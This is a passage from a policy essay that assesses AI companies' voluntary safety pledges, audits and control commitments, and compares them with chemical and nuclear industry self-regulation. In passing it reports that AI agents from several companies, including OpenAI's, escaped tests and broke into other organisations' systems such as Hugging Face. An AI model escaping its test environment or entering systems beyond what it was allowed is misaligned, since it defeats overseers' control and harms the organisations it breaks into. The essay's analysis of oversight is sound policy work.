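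These scores also rate documents, so a company could do well with a strong framework that it ignores. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025) noted that it was often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to paying for outside reviews of their compliance.

### What the latest ratings add

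The most recent broad rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, so the index does not cover the later break-in at Hugging Face.

Companies that appear in more than one of the three assessments can look very different in each:

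| Company | White House items with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The 73% measures whether Microsoft could show evidence of acting on each promise, while the 18% measures how its framework compares with risk management in older, more dangerous industries. Microsoft could truthfully quote the first number to a customer and a critic could truthfully quote the second, but neither is an estimate of how well Microsoft controls its models.

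The index's "existential safety" category includes how companies monitor and control their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in it, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

These grades are the averaged opinions of seven people who worked mostly from public material. The institute also sent the nine companies a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four didn't answer. One indicator is whether a company engaged with that survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. So the grade partly measures cooperation and agreement with the institute, though two indicators out of 37 probably don't explain an F.

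According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. He says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

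OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change and still keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, a customer can't predict what OpenAI will do under this rule without also predicting what its least careful competitor will do.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

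In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

OpenAI's pledge gave a percentage and a time limit but didn't specify how to calculate the share. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The pledge could mean that 20,000 chips would be used on the problem for all four years. It could also mean a fifth of the total computing those chips would do in four years, to be used at any time, so the work might get nothing until 2026. Or OpenAI might set aside 5% each year and add up the four years to get 20%. The pledge covered only the chips OpenAI had already secured in 2023, so if the company had a million chips by 2026, even 20,000 would be only 2% of its computing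 power. Outsiders couldn't check any of this because OpenAI didn't publish how many chips it had or how it used them.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never clearly explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%.

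OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. When US senators asked that summer whether it would honour the pledge, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had always meant the 20% for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports him, since it said the company expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is a much narrower purpose than the "AI safety" in Kwon's letter. For example, a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice is useful safety work, but it does little to help anyone control a superintelligence.

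The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI technically still has time. The evidence that the original team didn't get what it expected is fairly strong, because it comes from the team's leader as well as anonymous sources. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figures that would show whether the company as a whole is on course. An auditor with access to its computing records could probably find out in a few weeks, once OpenAI had said which projects count toward the pledge.

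### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give substantial help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards that the policy required, including filters for dangerous questions and tighter security for the weights. This had a downside for Anthropic, because such filters also block some harmless questions from biologists. The company kept its main promise, but about a week before the release it had made one part easier to meet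 by narrowing the security standard to exclude some of the threats from its own employees.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Version 3 dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also committed the company to a public roadmap for safety and regular risk reports.

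Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

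The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers described the industry's retreat from such pledges as a "moving goalpost". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that he welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it was nearly as strong in 2023, when the company also had competitors and still made the pledge. However, Anthropic had never promised to pause unconditionally. Earlier versions of its policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards in some circumstances if another developer was acting recklessly, and the company could always amend the policy. Anthropic also made the change openly and explained it. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the weaknesses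 in Anthropic's safeguards from its risk reports and METR's replies.

A customer who had relied on the 2023 promise would still be worse off. That promise was a conditional pledge to stop, like the ones OpenAI and Microsoft made in November 2026, and it lasted about two and a half years.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the title doesn't limit the accord to systems far smarter than people. The commitments have the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

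Six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft is not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
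2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These promises are much closer to controllability than the 2023 commitments were. The companies promised to find out whether their controls work and to have somebody else check. Agents from several of the companies had just broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which showed them why this matters.

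The accord has no penalties, though, and no designated enforcer. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but it's unclear how they would do that. Google can't inspect OpenAI's monitors, and if it noticed a weakness in a competitor's safeguards, it might have commercial reasons to publicise it, or to say nothing if its own safeguards had the same weakness.

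Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start and said the companies would do more. The accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In an NPR interview that Duball quotes, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied, in effect, that the accord was a step in the wrong direction. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

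The companies also set no deadlines at first, but added them on 3 December at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding, which seems more accurate.

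### What could outsiders confirm by the end of January?

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five things each company has agreed to do. The last two columns give assessments of how far an outsider could check each one and what a successful check would show.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could confirm | What that would show about control |
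|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company has announced a team and named its leader | Very little, since a company could rename a team it already has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and perhaps the terms, from both sides | Little until the auditor reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The contents, if the company publishes them in full | What the company plans to build, but not whether it works |
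| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only that the company says so, unless it publishes them or lets the auditor comment | How high the company has set its own bar |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | That the meeting took place, if the company or a director says so | That directors have discussed the controls |

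All five could happen on time without anybody testing a stop mechanism.

The auditor is the most promising item, but the companies have set no date for finishing the audit. They also haven't said what the auditor may see, and Altman's pledge of employee-like access has already run into trouble over the same question. Two weeks of reading policy documents would satisfy the December deadline as well as a year of trying to defeat the monitors. Some signatories may have little left to do, since OpenAI already counts its November pilots with outside evaluators towards the accord.

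The roadmap could be useful if companies make specific commitments in it, but a vague roadmap would also meet the 31 December deadline. If a company writes that it will "strengthen its ability to interrupt agents during 2027", no outsider could show that it had failed. Suppose it instead writes that by 30 June it will be able to halt any internal agent, and everything the agent has started, within 60 seconds, and that its auditor will publish the results of monthly drills. Outsiders would then know on 1 July whether the results existed, and soon afterwards whether they were any good.

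The word "aim" in the last item makes even the board meeting optional. A company that schedules the meeting for 30 January and then cancels it has arguably kept its promise. A company may also keep its "internal standards" private, and could then set them so low that its current systems already meet them.

Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments be specific, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months later on what each company had done. The December dates make the accord more specific than its 2023 predecessor, but they do much less to make it verifiable, because the companies haven't agreed to publish anything beyond the roadmap.

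### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible AI development, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on international affairs. The principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting two months earlier. LaCasse writes that, under the principles, developers will make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans will always remain in control of AI systems.

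It's unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Outsiders can confirm who signed and could eventually judge whether a company has become more open. But a single escape would break the principle about human control if it is read literally, and OpenAI signed it less than five months after its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The signatories presumably meant it as an aim. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of it that way at the time, saying that people should build AI as a tool and not as something "that we risk ceding control to".

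## When does a public promise bind a company?

Signing the Dumfries House Principles required almost nothing of a company. A company with no idea how to control its models could have signed as easily as one that had solved the problem, so the signature doesn't help outsiders tell the two apart. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that takes no sacrifice to make, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want the same thing. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can trust each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. A buyer has less reason to trust a seller who would make the same claim even if it were false.

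A costly signal is a statement or action that would cost a company much more if it couldn't do what it says. Suppose the coding agent's company offers customers $10,000 for every stop that takes longer than 30 seconds, and customers press stop 40,000 times a month. If one stop in 10,000 is late, the company pays $40,000 a month. If one in 100 is late, it pays $4 million. If the guarantee brings in $1 million of extra profit a month before these payments, only a company with a reliable stop gains by offering it, so customers can infer that a company offering it has a reliable stop. A $4 million advertising campaign wouldn't work as a signal, because it would cost the same whether or not the company's stop was reliable.

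### The price of breaking a promise

Keeping a promise may become expensive long after the company made it. A company that weighs only costs keeps its promise when

c < p × (F + R)

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that somebody finds and proves a breach, F is the legal penalty, and R is what the company would lose in business.

Say a company has promised not to release a model it can't control, and keeping the promise means a delay that costs $50 million. If p is 20% and F is $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, then F + R has to exceed $250 million. R must therefore exceed $249 million, so the fine makes almost no difference. If p were 80%, R would need to exceed only $61.5 million. With p at 20%, a fine of $300 million would be enough even if no customer left.

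Tests, outside reviews and incident reports affect p, the chance that somebody detects a breach multiplied by the chance that they can prove it. An 80% chance of detection and a 25% chance of proof give the 20% in the example. Vague wording reduces the chance of proof. If outsiders could prove only one in 40 detected breaches, p would drop to 2%, and R would have to exceed about $2.5 billion. Companies have a lot of influence over p because they write their own promises.

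Laws and contracts determine F, while customers determine R, but only if they can leave. A customer that has built its whole business around one company's agents may stay after a broken promise, especially if competitors seem no better.

The condition is a simplification. Some executives keep promises because they think they should. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so penalties are too weak a deterrent when a failure could do far more damage than that. And companies sometimes pass up safety measures that would pay for themselves. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the chemical company Dow worked with an environmental group, cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, and none accepted.

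### Accountability or cover?

Defenders of public promises argue that they give everyone else a standard for judging a company. When OpenAI announced its pilots with outside evaluators, critics could compare them with Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Without the pledge, they would have had only their own opinion of how much access was enough. Employees can quote a promise to their managers, and legislators can copy it into a bill. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that it supported the 2023 commitments partly in the hope that they would lead to binding rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) argues that governments and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws.

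Some promises become law. Companies pledged at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to have one. The White House has considered giving the September 2026 accord legal force too, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly warned in May 2026 that a "voluntary" review system could become a licensing regime. By August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this had already happened, and that President Trump was deciding when companies could release their strongest models under rules he refused to publish.

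Critics think promises mainly provide cover, because a company can sign something vague, point to it when legislators propose a law, and carry on as before. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's commentary on the 2023 commitments, observes that the companies promised to test models they would have tested anyway. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that voluntary review isn't real self-regulation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in distinguishing the two.

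Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled greenwashing in 2011 as publishing good environmental results while withholding bad ones. In their model, punishing greenwashing can lead some companies to disclose less, because silence is safer than a partial account. In 2022, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of a similar problem in AI, "audit-washing", in which an audit without clear standards gives false assurance. A weak review can then be worse than none. For example, the coding agent's customer might skip its own stop drill after reading "independently reviewed" on the sales page.

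In Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, from August 2026, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute criticised the White House's voluntary tests because outsiders knew neither what the tests covered nor how the models performed. He also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable after the government had cleared it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from October, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. These positions are largely compatible, since one can prefer self-regulation to a new law and still object to secret tests.

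OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation can also be read both ways. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that OpenAI's June blueprint would write state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and stop the states from making their own. That would make a few states' rules binding nationwide, but it would also prevent any state from requiring more.

### What would tell the two views apart

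Both views predict that companies will sign pledges and publish the documents they promised, so doing so is little evidence for either. If promises create accountability, companies should behave better after promising than similar companies that made no promise, and those that break their promises should suffer for it. If promises are cover, the companies with the most to hide should be especially keen to join, then improve no faster than other companies and resist whatever would raise p or F.

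There is some evidence that AI companies have resisted regulation. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) relays a report by The Information that a White House draft order for a joint public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both companies then signed the voluntary accord in September. Companies using the accord to deflect pressure for regulation would act this way, but so would executives who sincerely thought a regulator would do more harm than good.

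The AI industry has too few companies and too short a history to test the two views well. The chemical and nuclear industries have longer histories.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry, already poor, got worse. In 1989 the industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. This fits Jennifer Nash's finding that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts.

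Members agreed to more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't set levels of performance. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short by the time Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

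King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants above a certain size had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. A small plant that emitted 120 units counted as dirty if similar plants averaged 100, even though a larger plant that emitted 1,000 could score cleaner.

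The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. In the simpler statistical models, they also improved more slowly than non-members, but membership had no significant effect in a stricter model that compared each company with itself over time. The safest conclusion is that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, though the results don't show that it made them worse.

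Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the promise probably didn't cause it. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which would be an unusual but useful effect for a promise to have.

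The study covers emissions, not accidents or workers' safety, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. Still, the results fit the cover view much better than the accountability view. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that could explain these results. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may make less effort because membership already protects their reputation (moral hazard).

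The industry later strengthened its promise. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman responded to the findings by saying that the programme had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security scheme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The promise eventually created some accountability, but only after outsiders had measured whether members were keeping it. They could measure this because the law required plants to report their emissions.

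### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. On paper, it looks even less independent than an ordinary auditor. The utilities pay for it, and their chief executives make up its board, as a senior INPO official explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

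But INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect the plants, and according to an account published by the NRC, the federal regulator, the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show its assessments to the NRC, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Insurance adds to the pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators share the cost of a very large accident at any American plant, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The inspectors raised p in the condition, and the regulator and insurers raised F and R.

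The industry's record since then is good. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical reactor's output rose from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91%, while automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year to none at the average reactor. These are industry figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, there were no non-members for comparison. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, judged it highly successful but gave part of the credit to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

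James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists a shared crisis, compulsory membership and peer pressure among the reasons for INPO's success. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

INPO keeps its detailed evaluations of plants confidential, so it is a better model for making companies behave than for letting the public check.

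### Which conditions does AI share?

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, regulation and shared costs | Yes, through reputation and regulation |
| Number of companies | About 160 | 27 members in the NRC's account | Six signed the White House accord |
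| Somebody else inspects | No | Yes | Some companies, on terms they agreed to |
| Outsiders can compare results | Yes, from emissions reports | Partly, from figures such as shutdowns | Barely |
| A regulator can stop the activity | For breaking environmental law, not the codes | Yes | The EU can take models off its market; no general US licensing law |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

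Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, each of which could suffer for another's mistakes. The two industries differ most in competition. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs usually didn't lose its customers to another utility, but an AI developer that delays a model may lose them within weeks, so it has much more to lose by keeping a promise.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build something closer to INPO. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to 李, the new body could start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.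 It would write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

This could raise p considerably. The promise "We will keep humans in control" would be much easier to check if an accredited auditor had to measure it in a set way. But the planners haven't decided whether the body should run its own tests or how membership would work, and they don't expect Meta to be in the first round of assessments. 李 also quotes someone from an earlier industry forum who doubts the new body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up an organisation just to ease public worry.

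The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that whether a FINRA-style regulator works will depend on its design. Perhaps the most important design choice is whether a company can leave. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, which the federal government supervises, to do business with the public. If an AI developer could resign when an auditor found a fault, the regulator would have about as much power as the chemical association did.

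### Do insurers and large buyers demand proof?

An insurer should care about controllability because it would pay for the failures. Suppose a customer presses stop on an agent 1,000 times a year and each failed stop causes $50,000 of damage on average. The insurer should expect annual claims of $500,000 if one stop in 100 fails, but only $5,000 if one in 10,000 does. That difference would justify paying someone to test the agent before setting the premium.

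Many insurers are excluding AI instead. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to do so. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes between customers and insurers after a loss (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects disputes over the wording of the exclusions. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

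An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask whether anyone can stop the AI. Insurers' caution is understandable, because they have little history of losses to work from, and thousands of customers who use the same model could have the same failure on the same day. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she benefits if they worry about it, but the rest of the trade press reports the same trend. Exclusions might still help indirectly, because a business that knows it would bear the whole cost of a deleted database has a stronger reason to demand proof from its supplier. But Lucas and Hinton both report that many businesses haven't noticed they lack cover.

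In January 2026 Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, suggested that large customers, insurers and investors could all push AI companies into independent audits. He said he was having many conversations with insurers (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, writes its own standards and has donated to Brundage's institute because it wants auditors to check compliance with them. This is a promising start, but still far from the nuclear industry, where operators depend on insurance that they can hardly get without inspection.

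Large customers ask software suppliers for evidence, commonly a security audit or a certificate that the supplier manages AI according to an international standard. Those documents mostly cover the supplier's procedures, so a company could have both without ever timing how long its agent takes to stop. There is little public sign that large customers routinely ask for that measurement, though some may in private contracts.

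Government purchasing comes a little closer. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, make sure it has a fail-safe. These duties fall on the agency, which has to get the evidence from its supplier or produce its own. They also apply only to particular uses of AI, so a supplier doesn't have to prove that its most capable model is controllable in every setting.

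The government has had more influence over releases than over purchases, but it has little capacity to check models. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too small for systematic assessment and that vetting should be compulsory. Starting with a purchasing rule would be cheaper. Before buying the coding agent, an agency could require an independent tester to time several thousand stops, including some on a build server, and publish the results so that every other customer could use them.
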